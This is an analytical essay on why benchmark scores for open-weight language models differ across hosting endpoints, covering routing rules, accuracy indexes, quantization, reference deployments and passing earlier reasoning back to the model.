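In March 2026 OpenRouter made this kind of selection the default for requests that include tools. Oliva (2026) reports in *Auto Exacto* that the new system re-evaluates hosts about every five minutes on speed, tool-call errors and benchmark scores, and moves unusually poor performers to the back of the queue. The previous system favoured low prices. After the switch, the share of GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 requests with tool-call errors fell from about 8% to closer to 1%. DeepSeek V3.2's score on an airline customer-service benchmark rose from 69% to 74%, an increase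 Oliva calls statistically significant.

These figures come from the company that built the system, and the post appeared two days after the wider switch. If the DeepSeek result holds, it is the clearest example of the endpoint view's main point. A customer who requested DeepSeek V3.2 from OpenRouter before and after 10 March used the same model name at the same address. The weights stayed the same, and no host needed to change anything. A new rule for choosing between hosts was enough to move the score by five points.

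smitchaudhary draws a different lesson from Exacto, that OpenRouter had to create a special route "just to expose the quality in the base weights". That reading assumes that the weights have a quality of their own which good hosts reveal. So both sides can claim Exacto as evidence. It shows that customers care about the service they get, and it leaves open whether the best available service should count as the model's true level.

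### Four meanings of "typical"

A buyer with one host needs that host's score. Someone who wants a single number for what users of a model generally get has to combine many endpoints, and the result depends heavily on how. Take an invented model with four hosts:

| Host | Share of use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80 |
| B | 30% | 76 |
| C | 15% | 70 |
| D (the cheapest) | 5% | 40 |

The usage-weighted mean is

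0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 76 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 40 = 75.3

The plain mean is (80 + 76 + 70 + 40)/4 = 66.5. The median is 73, halfway between the two middle scores, 76 and 70. The cheapest host's score is 40.

If the shares count requests and users' tasks resemble the benchmark, 75.3% is the chance that a randomly chosen request gets a right answer. A buyer who picked a host at random from the list could expect the plain mean, 66.5%. The median describes a mid-ranked host, and a buyer who sorts by price will get 40%. The plain mean depends heavily on Host D. It would rise by almost nine points if D left the market, although this would affect only one request in twenty. The median has the opposite weakness, since it would stay at 73% even if D's score fell to zero.

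Many customers let a router choose the host, so the score they can expect also depends on the router's rule. According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, the default for ordinary requests is to set aside hosts with recent outages, take the cheapest of the rest and divide requests among them in proportion to 1/price². Suppose that in the example D charges $1 per million tokens and the others charge $2, and that all four are candidates. D then receives four times as many requests as each of the others, or 57% of the total against 14% each. The expected score across these four endpoints is 55.1, about 20 points below the usage-weighted mean for the same four across the whole market.

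Measured differences between these averages can be much smaller. For gpt-oss-120b on the airline benchmark, Oliva gives an average of 55% across hosts and 53% for the old price-weighted route. That gap could easily be noise.

"Share of use" also needs a definition, because a host's share of requests, of tokens and of customers' spending can be very different. Token figures are the easiest to find, but weighting by tokens would count a host more heavily if it wasted them. OpenRouter occasionally sees a host use 30% more tokens than the median on the same tasks, perhaps because the model is looping.

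### Who knows how use is spread

The cheapest-host score requires the least data, only a price list and one benchmark result. The price list has to be current, though. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that 5.5% of the price listings for open models on OpenRouter changed in a given week. The cheapest host can be the model's own developer. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, an investor's analysis from mid-2026, shows 17 hosts offering DeepSeek V4 Pro at prices that differ by up to a factor of four. DeepSeek itself is the cheapest, so the cheapest-host score for that model is the score of the first-party API.

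The plain mean and the median require a score from every host and a rule for what counts as a host. Anyone with a budget can collect these scores, but the cost depends on the model. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 hosts that had appeared on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024. In the final month of their data, 14 open models had at least ten hosts each, while 137 had only one. For those 137, all four meanings of "typical" give the same score, at least among OpenRouter's hosts.

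A usage-weighted mean needs each host's share of one model's use, which nobody outside the industry can see in full. Each host knows its own traffic, and OpenRouter knows the traffic it forwards. For each model, OpenRouter publishes the tokens handled by the ten largest hosts, but its customers are disproportionately young technology companies, and its data exclude people who go directly to a host. The missing traffic is large. Demirer and colleagues report that OpenRouter handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025 up to early December, while Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed 100 trillion in the second quarter. Both totals include closed models. Li and colleagues had request logs from AI Ping, but they normalised the published figures to avoid revealing customers' volumes.

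Other recent figures combine all the models that a host serves. OpenRouter's *Providers* gave daily and monthly token counts for 67 hosts in May 2026. In a snapshot for 27 November 2026 from Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a third-party tracker, DeepSeek handled 16.7% of OpenRouter's tokens, Tencent 12.5%, DeepInfra 7.8% and a host called Wafer 5.3%. Vantage estimates that DeepSeek's tokens brought in only 3.9% of the money, so weighting by spending would give its endpoint far less weight than weighting by tokens.

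Vantage also estimates that DeepSeek's own endpoint processed 6.14 trillion tokens of V4.1 Flash that day. The snapshot has no matching total for the other hosts, so it can't be used to calculate DeepSeek's share of the model's use. But the estimate suggests that "what users typically get" may sometimes be the developer's own service rather than a cheap copy of it.

An evaluator can avoid the weighting problem for one group of users by sending the benchmark through the route those users use. OpenRouter already runs its benchmarks through default routing, and it also tests individual endpoints. Benchmark requests can still reach different hosts than ordinary traffic does. For instance, if a request sets an output limit, OpenRouter sends it only to hosts that support answers of that length, so a benchmark with a high limit may skip the hosts that would have cut answers short.

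### Scores with a name and a date

The argument from repairs is also the main objection to hosted scores, which is that they have no fixed value and that the hosts' faults are counted against the model.

The reply is that a score for a named endpoint on a stated date is well defined. In the earlier notation, it is S(w, d, h), where d is whatever the endpoint was running at the time. Clark dates Artificial Analysis' early results for gpt-oss-120b to 11 August 2025. Azure's 80.0% from that set remains a correct result after the repair, just as a temperature reading remains correct after the weather changes. Reporting it doesn't assign blame. It becomes misleading only when somebody drops the host and the date and reports 80.0% as the model's score. People often drop the deployment from developers' published scores in the same way when they copy them into comparison tables.

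OpenRouter publishes scores of roughly this kind. According to *Auto Exacto*, the technical documentation for its routing system, each benchmark run goes to one specified endpoint and cannot fall back on another. The harness runs GPQA Diamond ten times at a temperature of 0.5 and the airline benchmark once at temperature 0. Each endpoint's current score covers a rolling window of 32 days and appears on the model's public page. A window that long smooths out noise, but it also mixes results from before and after a repair, so old mistakes would keep affecting a repaired endpoint's score for weeks.

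Endpoint scores still need something to be compared with. OpenRouter flags an endpoint when its score falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline, which is the median across hosts during roughly the first 21 days of benchmarking. If most hosts run the same faulty version of an inference engine, the median reflects the fault and none of them stands out. Setting the baseline early makes this more likely, because hosting faults are most common just after a model's launch, as Oliva also notes. The baseline may then be too low for a model whose hosts later improve. Comparing endpoints with a reference deployment would catch a fault that all the hosts share.

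The reply works less well for a typical score than for a single endpoint's. An average can change as customers move between endpoints, even if every endpoint stays the same. In Vantage's snapshot, Tencent's share of OpenRouter's tokens had fallen by 34.1 percentage points in a week. If host A in the invented example lost 34 points of its share to host C, the usage-weighted mean would drop from 75.3 to 71.9. A typical score therefore has to come with the date and source of both its usage weights and its measurements.

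Even a named endpoint may contain more than one deployment. smitchaudhary recalls a fault at Anthropic that sent some short requests for its closed model Claude to servers configured for long ones. How much it affected customers depended on which platform they used. A company hosting open models can have the same problem, in which case a benchmark run averages over whichever servers handled its requests. Once the host changes its software, outsiders can't repeat the measurement. They can download the weights again years later, but they have to take an old endpoint score on trust unless the evaluator kept the responses.

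## How far hosted scores fall below the reference

It would hardly matter which score counts as the model's own if most hosts came within a point or two of the reference score, or fell behind it only in the first days after a release. In measurements from 2026, most endpoints of popular models came close to the reference, but about one in ten fell far behind. An earlier comparison that included less familiar hosts found much larger gaps.

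### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August 2026 and followed it with version 1.1 on 9 November. For each model, the company runs the developer's official weights on its own hardware and treats that deployment as the reference. It then gives the same tasks to every endpoint it covers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three tests:

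| Test | Tasks | Runs | Attempts per endpoint | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500: tool calling | 500 | 3 | 1,500 | Limits on tools, badly parsed tool calls |
| HLE-250: very hard academic questions | 250 | 10 | 2,500 | Output limits, reduced reasoning effort, quantization |
| AA-LCR-25: reasoning over long documents | 25 | 25 | 625 | Small context windows, cut-off input, empty replies |

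Each long-document question contains about 100,000 tokens, so that test alone sends more than 60 million tokens to every endpoint.

The index divides the endpoint's score on each test by the reference deployment's score and averages the three ratios. If T, R and L are the endpoint's scores on tool calling, hard reasoning and long documents, and asterisks mark the reference's scores, then

Index = 100 × (T/T* + R/R* + L/L*)/3

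An endpoint that matches the reference scores 100%. Because the index uses ratios, a small difference in points can look large on a hard test. If the reference answers 20% of the questions correctly, an endpoint that answers 18% correctly scores 90%.

Artificial Analysis gives every result a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the variation between runs. If n runs have a standard deviation of s, the interval extends t·s/√n on each side of the mean. Here t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger with fewer runs. Version 1.1 increased the long-document test from 10 runs to 25. This lowers t/√n from 0.72 to 0.41, so the interval shrinks by about 42% if the runs vary as much as before. The tool-calling test has three runs and a t/√n of 2.48, but its scores should vary less because each run covers 500 tasks.

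Artificial Analysis combines the three intervals in quadrature, meaning that it adds their squares. With equal weights, half-widths of h₁, h₂ and h₃ give a half-width for the whole index of

H = √(h₁² + h₂² + h₃²)/3

If the half-widths are 6, 3 and 6 points after allowing for the reference's own uncertainty, H is √81/3, or 3 points. An endpoint at 98% would then count as matching the reference, and one at 95% would not. The intervals account for randomness between runs but not for the choice of questions. That is fair for comparing endpoints, since they all get the same questions, but 25 questions are a narrow sample of long-document work.

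Artificial Analysis picked subsets that overweight hard tasks and left out tool-calling categories in which nearly every model does well, which makes the gap look larger than it would be for most users. So an index of 90% doesn't mean that one ordinary request in ten goes wrong.

Other choices make the gap look smaller. The harness uses the highest reasoning mode and the longest output that the endpoint supports, while a customer who keeps the default settings may get less reasoning or shorter outputs. When an endpoint has several runs from the same day, Artificial Analysis uses the one with the fewest errors, so an unreliable endpoint can still get a good result.

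### Results for five models

The table summarises the results that Artificial Analysis listed for five open models between August and November 2026. It leaves out endpoints without an accuracy result.

| Model | Date of listing | Endpoints | Lowest | Median | Highest | Endpoints below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | November | 25 | 67% | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | November | 15 | 78% | 98% | 104% | 2 |
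| Kimi K3 | November | 11 | 95% | 99% | 101% | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | October | 11 | 73% | 98% | 100% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August | 9 | 97% | 101% | 107% | 0 |

Of the 71 endpoints, 64 scored at least 90%. The median hosted score is nearly the same as the reference score for all five models. The mean is a little lower where a few endpoints do badly. For GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows 22 endpoints between 95% and 99% and three at 67%, 73% and 77%. The mean of all 25 is 94.5%, but hardly any endpoint scores at that level, because most are near the reference and a few are far below it.

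The composite can hide a severe fault. The gpt-oss-120b endpoints that scored 22% on tool calling against the reference's 37% had a ratio of 59.5%. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be

(59.5 + 100 + 100)/3 ≈ 86.5%

Customers would learn little from the 86.5% figure, because what they lose at this endpoint depends on how they use the model. Someone who only asks science questions would lose nothing, while someone running a programming agent, which depends on tool calls, could lose about two-fifths of the model's performance.

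GLM-5.2 had a different problem, restrictive output limits. Artificial Analysis found that these stopped responses before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference or less on the hard academic questions. An endpoint that lost half on that test and nothing on the others would have an index of 83%. In October, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* listed the hosts DeepInfra at 73% and Scaleway at 75%, so their endpoints must have lost more than half on the hard questions or scored below the reference on the other tests too.

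An endpoint that fails one test completely still has an index of 66.7% if it matches the reference on the other two. The lowest GLM-5.3 endpoint, at 67%, might have failed this way, although smaller losses on all three tests would give the same result. A buyer needs the three separate scores to distinguish a service that is slightly worse at everything from one that can't do a particular job at all.

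For other models, there is almost no gap. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* puts all eleven endpoints between 95% and 101% of the reference score, with Moonshot's own at 100%. In August, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* put DeepSeek's first-party API at 107% and six of the nine endpoints above 100%. Scores can exceed 100% because the reference is a measured deployment with its own noise and isn't guaranteed to be the best one. The DeepSeek reference may have scored slightly low, since most endpoints scored above it.

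The gpt-oss-120b results also changed between August and November. The August listing, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, has accuracy results for 16 endpoints, with a median of 92%. By November the median had risen to 98%, mostly because the list had changed. Four endpoints that had scored between 70% and 89% were no longer listed, and two of the three endpoints with results only in November scored 100%. For the twelve endpoints with results in both months, the median rose only from 97% to 97.5%.

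Eleven of those twelve still rose, by between 1 and 6 points. The hosts may all have improved their service, but changes in the measurement could also explain such a widespread rise. Version 1.1 corrected the answer keys for two of the 25 long-document questions and changed the language model that judges the answers. Every endpoint's score also depends on the same reference, so a slightly lower reference score would raise them all. A gain of 2 or 3 points between the two listings is therefore weak evidence that a host improved its service. Google Vertex's rise from 72% to 78% is more likely to include a real change, though Vertex still scored the lowest of the 15 endpoints.

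### Failed requests and Epoch AI's larger gaps

Epoch AI had earlier found a much wider spread. It ran GPQA Diamond four times at each host for several open models, using credits that OpenRouter paid for. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that, among 15 hosts, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at Together AI and Fireworks but below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud. That gap of about 40 points is too large to be chance, since each score is an average of four runs.

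The problems included rate limits, empty or shortened responses, output limits lower than advertised, and settings that did not reach the model correctly. Epoch AI concluded that faults and instability at the host are the largest source of evaluation errors.

Part of the spread depends on how an evaluator treats failed requests. Suppose a deployment answers a share a of the questions correctly whenever it replies, but a share f of the questions gets no reply even after retries. If the evaluator marks those questions wrong, the score is

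S = (1 − f) × a

A host that runs the weights perfectly, with a = 80%, will score 40% if half the questions get no reply. A host that always replies but has damaged the model could also score 40%. The first host's customers can retry later or use another host as a backup, while the second's get wrong answers and may not notice.

Epoch's three retries can greatly raise a hosted score. In Artificial Analysis' speed and reliability tests of November 2026, DeepInfra's endpoint for gpt-oss-120b failed 31.6% of requests, although its accuracy index was 98%. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, that failure rate would lower the score to about 55% if the evaluator never retried. With three retries and independent failures, only 0.316⁴, or about 1%, of the questions would remain unanswered, and the score would be 79%. Real failures tend to cluster when a server is overloaded, so the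 actual score with retries would be somewhere between 55% and 79%. The accuracy index and the failure rate can both be correct for one endpoint, so a hosted score needs a statement of how the evaluator counted errors.

Epoch's test and the index also cover different hosts. Neither Mancer nor AtlasCloud appears in Artificial Analysis' listings for the five models above. The index concentrates on widely used models with many hosts, including large cloud companies and established specialists. Its medians therefore describe the better-known part of the market and don't show that hosting in general has improved since Epoch's comparison.

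Timing is another difference, since Epoch tested GLM-4.6 while it was still new, when hosting faults are most common. The index doesn't show a simple relation between a model's age and its hosted scores. Kimi K3 was four months old in November 2026 and had no endpoint below 95%, while gpt-oss-120b was fifteen months old and had two near 80%. But most of these listings date from months after a model's release, so they would miss faults that hosts fixed in the first weeks.

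### Different output without a lower score

Auditors can check whether a host has changed a model without running expensive benchmarks, by comparing the endpoint's text with text from a trusted copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for 31 endpoints hosting Llama models. They sent the same prompts to each endpoint and to a copy of Meta's released weights, collected several answers to each prompt, and tested whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution. They found a difference for 11 of the endpoints.

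Those endpoints and models are now old, but Parikh found a similar pattern in an October 2026 audit of 96 endpoints. Parikh identified 92 of them as the model their host claimed to serve, but 22 of the 96 differed from other endpoints of the same model. Since only four endpoints were not identified as the claimed model, at least 18 of those 22 passed as the right one. Hosts therefore seem to substitute another model much less often than they run the right one differently.

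Comparing an endpoint with its peers, like comparing it with OpenRouter's median baseline, can't show which side caused a difference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin avoided this problem by comparing each endpoint with the released weights, although their result still depended on how they ran those weights.

It would also be a mistake to read "22 of 96 differed" as "22 of 96 were worse". A benchmark score uses only a small part of the information in a model's output. Let q(x) be the probability that an endpoint produces the text x in reply to a question. The chance of a correct answer is the sum of q(x) over all the texts that the harness would mark correct:

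p = Σ q(x), over all correct x

Two endpoints can have very different values of q(x) and the same p. One might write "The answer is 28" and the other "So we get 28". A test with enough samples would easily distinguish them, but the harness would mark both correct. A different distribution can raise the score if it moves probability from wrong answers to right ones.

The total variation distance between two endpoints' output distributions limits how far their expected scores can differ. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of texts. The correct answers are one such set, so p cannot differ between the endpoints by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.02 on every question, the expected scores are within 2 points of each other. If it is 0.5, they could differ by anywhere from 0 to 50 points, and only running a benchmark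 can show how much.

An endpoint may also pass an identity test that uses short answers and then fail a benchmark that needs 40,000 tokens of reasoning, because the short answers never reached the endpoint's output limit. An audit of only completed replies will also miss rejected requests, since they produce no text to compare.

### Whether cheaper hosts score lower

Many users suspect that providers lower prices by reducing quality. The index lets readers compare the cheapest and most expensive endpoints for four of the models. For the November listings, the table shows the cost of one task from Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index. For the other listings, it shows a blended price per million tokens, which assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token.

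| Model | Highest price as a multiple of the lowest | Accuracy of cheapest endpoint | Accuracy of most expensive endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, November | 76.7 | 96% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b, November | 10.5 | 100% | 92% |
| GLM-5.2, October | 6.9 | 73% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August | 10.9 | 107% | 101% |

For three of the four models, the cheapest endpoint was more accurate than the most expensive one. The exception, GLM-5.2, had poor results at both ends of the price range, and several endpoints priced in between matched the reference.

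Pairs like these leave out most of the endpoints, so the whole list is a better guide. In the November listing from Artificial Analysis for gpt-oss-120b, the rank correlation between cost and accuracy is −0.08 across 15 endpoints. For GLM-5.3, it is +0.03 across the 25 endpoints with accuracy results. A value of +1 would mean that accuracy rose with every increase in price, so both figures show effectively no relation. He and colleagues' median of +0.05 is similarly close to zero.

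The five cheapest GLM-5.3 endpoints with results all scored between 96% and 99%. The five most expensive scored 67%, 73%, 98%, 98% and 99%. Multiverse Computing runs the cheapest endpoint and charges about a fifth as much per task as the next cheapest host. The company sells compressed models, so its 96% score might come from altered weights, but even then a customer would lose little on these tests.

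Paying more for an endpoint often buys speed rather than accuracy. Artificial Analysis lists two GLM-5.3 endpoints from a host called Supernova, both labelled as 4-bit. One costs $2.22 per task and takes 11.3 minutes, and the other costs $9.85 and takes 5.6 minutes. Both have an accuracy of 99%. A faster endpoint can also be less accurate. In August, DeepInfra's "Turbo" endpoint for gpt-oss-120b produced tokens four times as fast as its ordinary one, but its accuracy was 84%, compared with 97% for the ordinary one. Artificial Analysis does not explain the accuracy gap, so it may be unrelated to the speed.

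Cheaper hosts may also fail more requests, which the accuracy index doesn't capture. The two cheapest hosts of gpt-oss-120b in November, CoreWeave and DeepInfra, failed 11.9% and 31.6% of requests, while no other host failed more than 7.8%. A benchmark run without retries would make both look much worse than their accuracy indexes of 100% and 98%. The GLM-5.3 results don't show this pattern. Its five cheapest endpoints with accuracy results each failed at most 1% of requests, and one of the more expensive endpoints had the highest failure rate, 18.9%.

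Among the hosts that Artificial Analysis covers, these data are enough to reject the rule that a cheap host is probably a bad one. They don't show whether a host that lowers its price also lowers its quality. Finding out would require tracking the same hosts as their prices changed, because hosts can be cheap for unrelated reasons, such as better hardware or a willingness to lose money on new customers. The evidence is weakest for obscure hosts, among which Epoch found the lowest scores.

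### Limits that last and faults that hosts repair

How much a gap matters to the wider question depends partly on how long it lasts. A fault that the host fixes in a week does little harm to later buyers, while a permanent limit affects everyone who uses the endpoint.

Some faults are short-lived, like those at Groq and Azure, where Willison recorded quick recoveries in August 2025. Wrong templates, ignored reasoning settings and misread tool calls are usually mistakes. A host gains little by keeping them and can often fix them with a software update.

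Output limits are more likely to last because a host may have chosen them deliberately. An answer takes up server memory while it is being generated, so a host that caps answer length can serve more customers with the same hardware. Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring endpoints of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many output tokens as the reference. Either a low limit or reduced reasoning effort could cause this. Artificial Analysis also reports that some gpt-oss-120b endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested effort level, which is closer to Azure's old fault than to a deliberate limit.

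Context windows can also be a lasting limit, but how much they matter depends on the task. Cloudflare's gpt-oss-120b endpoint had an index of 70% in August and a window of 116,000 tokens, the smallest window of the 20 endpoints in the listing. A question of 100,000 tokens would leave about 16,000 for reasoning and the answer, which may explain part of the loss. One GLM-5.3 endpoint has a window of 164,000 tokens, while most others offer a million, but its index is still 97% because the test documents fit. A customer with a 300,000-token document could not use that endpoint for it.

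The index provides less evidence than users might expect for quantization, the cause they suspect most often. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* labels three of the endpoints with October accuracy results as 4-bit. Of these, Nebius scored 100%, Parasail 98% and DeepInfra 73%. Two hosts labeled 8-bit, Novita and SiliconFlow, scored 98% and 99%. Using a 4-bit format therefore can't by itself account for DeepInfra's result, although a poor 4-bit conversion could. Supernova's 99% is further evidence of this, since the reference deployment for GLM-5.3 uses 8-bit weights. Quantization probably causes some small losses, but an index with intervals of a few points can't separate a 1% loss from noise.

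A host can remove an output limit as easily as it can update a template, so the two groups overlap, and outsiders often can't tell which one they are looking at. With gpt-oss-120b, Google Vertex was ten points behind most hosts on AIME in August 2025, and its accuracy index was still the lowest in November 2026. A major host can therefore remain well below the others more than a year after a model's release, even while most of its competitors match the reference. Because the tests differ, these results don't show whether a single cause persisted.

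## Whether an open model has one reference deployment

The reference score is a single number only if every deployment built from the developer's recipe scores the same. But recipes leave some choices open, and some of these change the score.

### Native precision

Full precision, meaning 16-bit weights, used to be the obvious standard, and a host that used fewer bits was cutting costs. This standard no longer works for many popular open models, because their developers release the weights in fewer bits. A model's native precision is the format in which its developer trained it or released it for use.

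gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts hold most of the weights, so shrinking them saves the most memory. OpenAI and Moonshot released the experts in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 and kept other parts, such as the attention layers, in 16 bits. DeepSeek went further with its V4 family. NVIDIA's catalogue lists V4 Pro with 4-bit experts and everything else in 8 bits, and the newer V4.1 Flash is split the same way.

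In MXFP4, each group of 32 weights shares a scale factor. Every weight in the group is that factor times 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If the factor is 1/4, a weight of 0.6 is 2.4 times the factor, which rounds to 2 times the factor, or 0.5. Rounding a finished 16-bit model this way introduces errors that were not present during its training.

Quantization-aware training avoids much of this problem. The training program rounds the weights before each calculation, measures the rounded model's error, and applies the correction to a more precise copy of the weights. The model therefore learns weights that work after rounding. Moonshot used this method to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, for a 4-bit integer format. Willison (2025) noted in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that the download was 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB for the earlier Kimi K2. Moonshot calls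 the saving lossless, but an outsider could check that only by comparing the model with a more precise version of the same weights.

A host can copy a native 4-bit model's MXFP4 weights into a 16-bit format without changing any values, so serving the model in 16 bits doesn't make it more faithful to the original. A "16-bit" label on a gpt-oss-120b endpoint is therefore no evidence of better weights.

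Even "16-bit" can refer to either of two formats, BF16 or FP16. FP16 stores a number's digits in 10 bits and BF16 in 7, but BF16 covers a wider range of sizes. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six small models in both formats on the same hardware at temperature 0. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, though different text doesn't necessarily change the score. Pape and colleagues used FP16 to compare engines, whereas Artificial Analysis uses BF16 for its reference deployment of Meta's Muse Spark Open.

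GLM-5.2 raises a different problem because Z.ai published it in both 16-bit and 8-bit versions, so an evaluator has to pick one. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the 8-bit version because, judging from a listing on OpenRouter, Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI also reproduced two published scores to check that using the 8-bit version did not significantly reduce performance.

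CAISI follows what the developer serves, while Artificial Analysis uses the highest precision that the developer recommends. Both rules lead to the same file for gpt-oss-120b, but they could lead two evaluators to different files for GLM-5.2. Each evaluator would then have a good reason to call its result the reference score.

### Choices that a recipe leaves open

A deployment's configuration includes more than the number format. Artificial Analysis publishes the configurations of its reference deployments, which it builds from the developers' recommended settings and from recipes for the inference engines vLLM and SGLang. The table shows some of these settings for six models.

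| Model | Nvidia processors | Engine | Weights | Cache | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 GB200 | vLLM 0.31.0 | 4-bit experts, 8-bit rest | 8-bit | Off |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 B200 | SGLang 0.5.18 | 8-bit | 8-bit | On |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4 GB200 | SGLang 0.5.21 | 8-bit | 8-bit | Off |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 B200 | SGLang 0.5.13 | 4-bit experts, 16-bit rest | 16-bit | Not listed |
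| Kimi K3 | 8 B300 | SGLang 0.5.16 | 4-bit experts, 16-bit rest | Not listed | Off |
| Muse Spark Open | 16 GB200 | SGLang development build | 16-bit | Not listed | Not listed |

The cache stores intermediate results for the tokens the model has already processed, so its number format can affect the answer separately from the format of the weights. Speculative decoding speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check the guesses together. With exact arithmetic, the check would leave the model's choices unchanged, but rounding can alter some of them, a problem *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) examines.

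Some differences between the rows come from the models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, for example, need parsers written for their own tool-call formats. Other differences come from choices another evaluator could reasonably make differently. The GLM-5.3 reference deployment accepts only 262,144 tokens, so it would fail on longer documents that most hosts can handle.

The configurations for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Muse Spark Open specify the exact revision of the files on Hugging Face, while the other three specify only the repository. A developer can later correct a chat template or a default setting in that repository, so somebody who rebuilds one of those other three references next year may not get the same deployment.

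For Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to apply a separate fix to the tool-call parser in SGLang. Leaving a known bug in the reference would make little sense, but fixing it requires a judgement about which behaviour is a fault. Epoch AI lists bugs in the reference implementation among the reasons scores differ from published ones. Fixes may also bias the reference score towards the highest attained score, because an evaluator is more likely to look for bugs when a score seems too low than when it seems too high.

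### DeepSeek's own endpoint

The other obvious candidate for the reference is the developer's own API, which may score differently from a self-hosted deployment. In its launch notice for the Endpoint Accuracy Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that DeepSeek's endpoint for V4 Pro scored slightly above the self-hosted reference. The endpoint's score in the August listing was 107%.

Some of that lead may be noise. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), the first version of the index had an average confidence interval of ±5.5 points, including the reference's own uncertainty. That average covers 45 endpoints, so the interval for DeepSeek's may have been wider or narrower. DeepSeek's lead of 7 points is just outside the average interval, but it was also the highest result of nine endpoints. If the endpoint and the reference contribute equally to the interval,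 each endpoint's standard error is about 2 points, and the best of nine equally good endpoints would lead their average by about 3 points through luck.

DeepSeek's result would be about 106% if measured against the median endpoint instead of the reference. The November version of the index has narrower intervals, averaging ±4.3 points, but it replaced V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash, so it didn't retest the V4 Pro result.

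The result shows that an outsider using public weights and software can come close to the developer's own service, but not that DeepSeek's deployment is better or what would make it better. DeepSeek might use different software, format prompts differently or allow longer answers. Repeated runs of both deployments on the same tasks would show whether DeepSeek's consistently scores higher. Finding the cause would require changing one part at a time, which outsiders can do only in their own deployment.

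Evaluators also have practical reasons to avoid a first-party API. Epoch AI suggests that a first-party API could serve as a reference but notes that it often has weaker data security than other hosts, which matters for benchmarks with secret questions. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers instead of using the developers' APIs, and warned that those APIs might give different results. Other people can also rebuild a self-hosted reference after the developer changes its service.

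### Passing earlier reasoning back

Two deployments can load the same weights file on the same engine and still feed the model different text. MiniMax reported an unusually large effect of this kind for its open-weight model M2. According to Epoch AI, M2's scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own API implementation and the standard Chat Completions interface that OpenAI introduced.

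MiniMax (2025) more specifically attributes the 23 points to whether M2's earlier reasoning is kept or discarded as the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Suppose a customer wants to change a flight. The model looks up the booking, works out that the fare allows changes but not refunds, and then searches for other flights. If the program sends back only the tool calls and their results, the model loses its conclusion about the fare. It has to work that out again, and may get it wrong.

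*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the two cases formally. Let Hₜ be the conversation history at step t, rₜ the model's reasoning, aₜ its action and oₜ the tool's output. If the plus signs mean adding text to the end of the history, then

With reasoning kept: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + rₜ + aₜ + oₜ

With reasoning dropped: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

The missing text adds up, because every later step lacks all the earlier reasoning. MiniMax published these results in November 2025:

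| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: customer service | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp: web research | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA: general assistant tasks | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repair | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax published these figures itself, without error bars or the number of runs, in a post where it also recommends its API. The company's accounts are also not fully consistent. In the 2026 paper, it lists software engineering among the areas with particularly large gains but gives no numbers, while software repair gained the least in the 2025 results. The direction of the effect is still easy to believe, because MiniMax trained M2 on transcripts in which reasoning and tool use alternate, so a history without the reasoning differs from what the model learned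 from.

The standard interface had no way to send the reasoning back in later requests, so MiniMax added a field for it to its own version. Other hosts can do the same, so the 23 points don't depend on anything private to MiniMax. The client program, which is part of the harness, must save and return the reasoning. In the deployment, the endpoint must accept it and the chat template must put it into the model's input. If any of these steps fails, the model may still give a normal-looking answer, so the evaluator can easily miss the fault.

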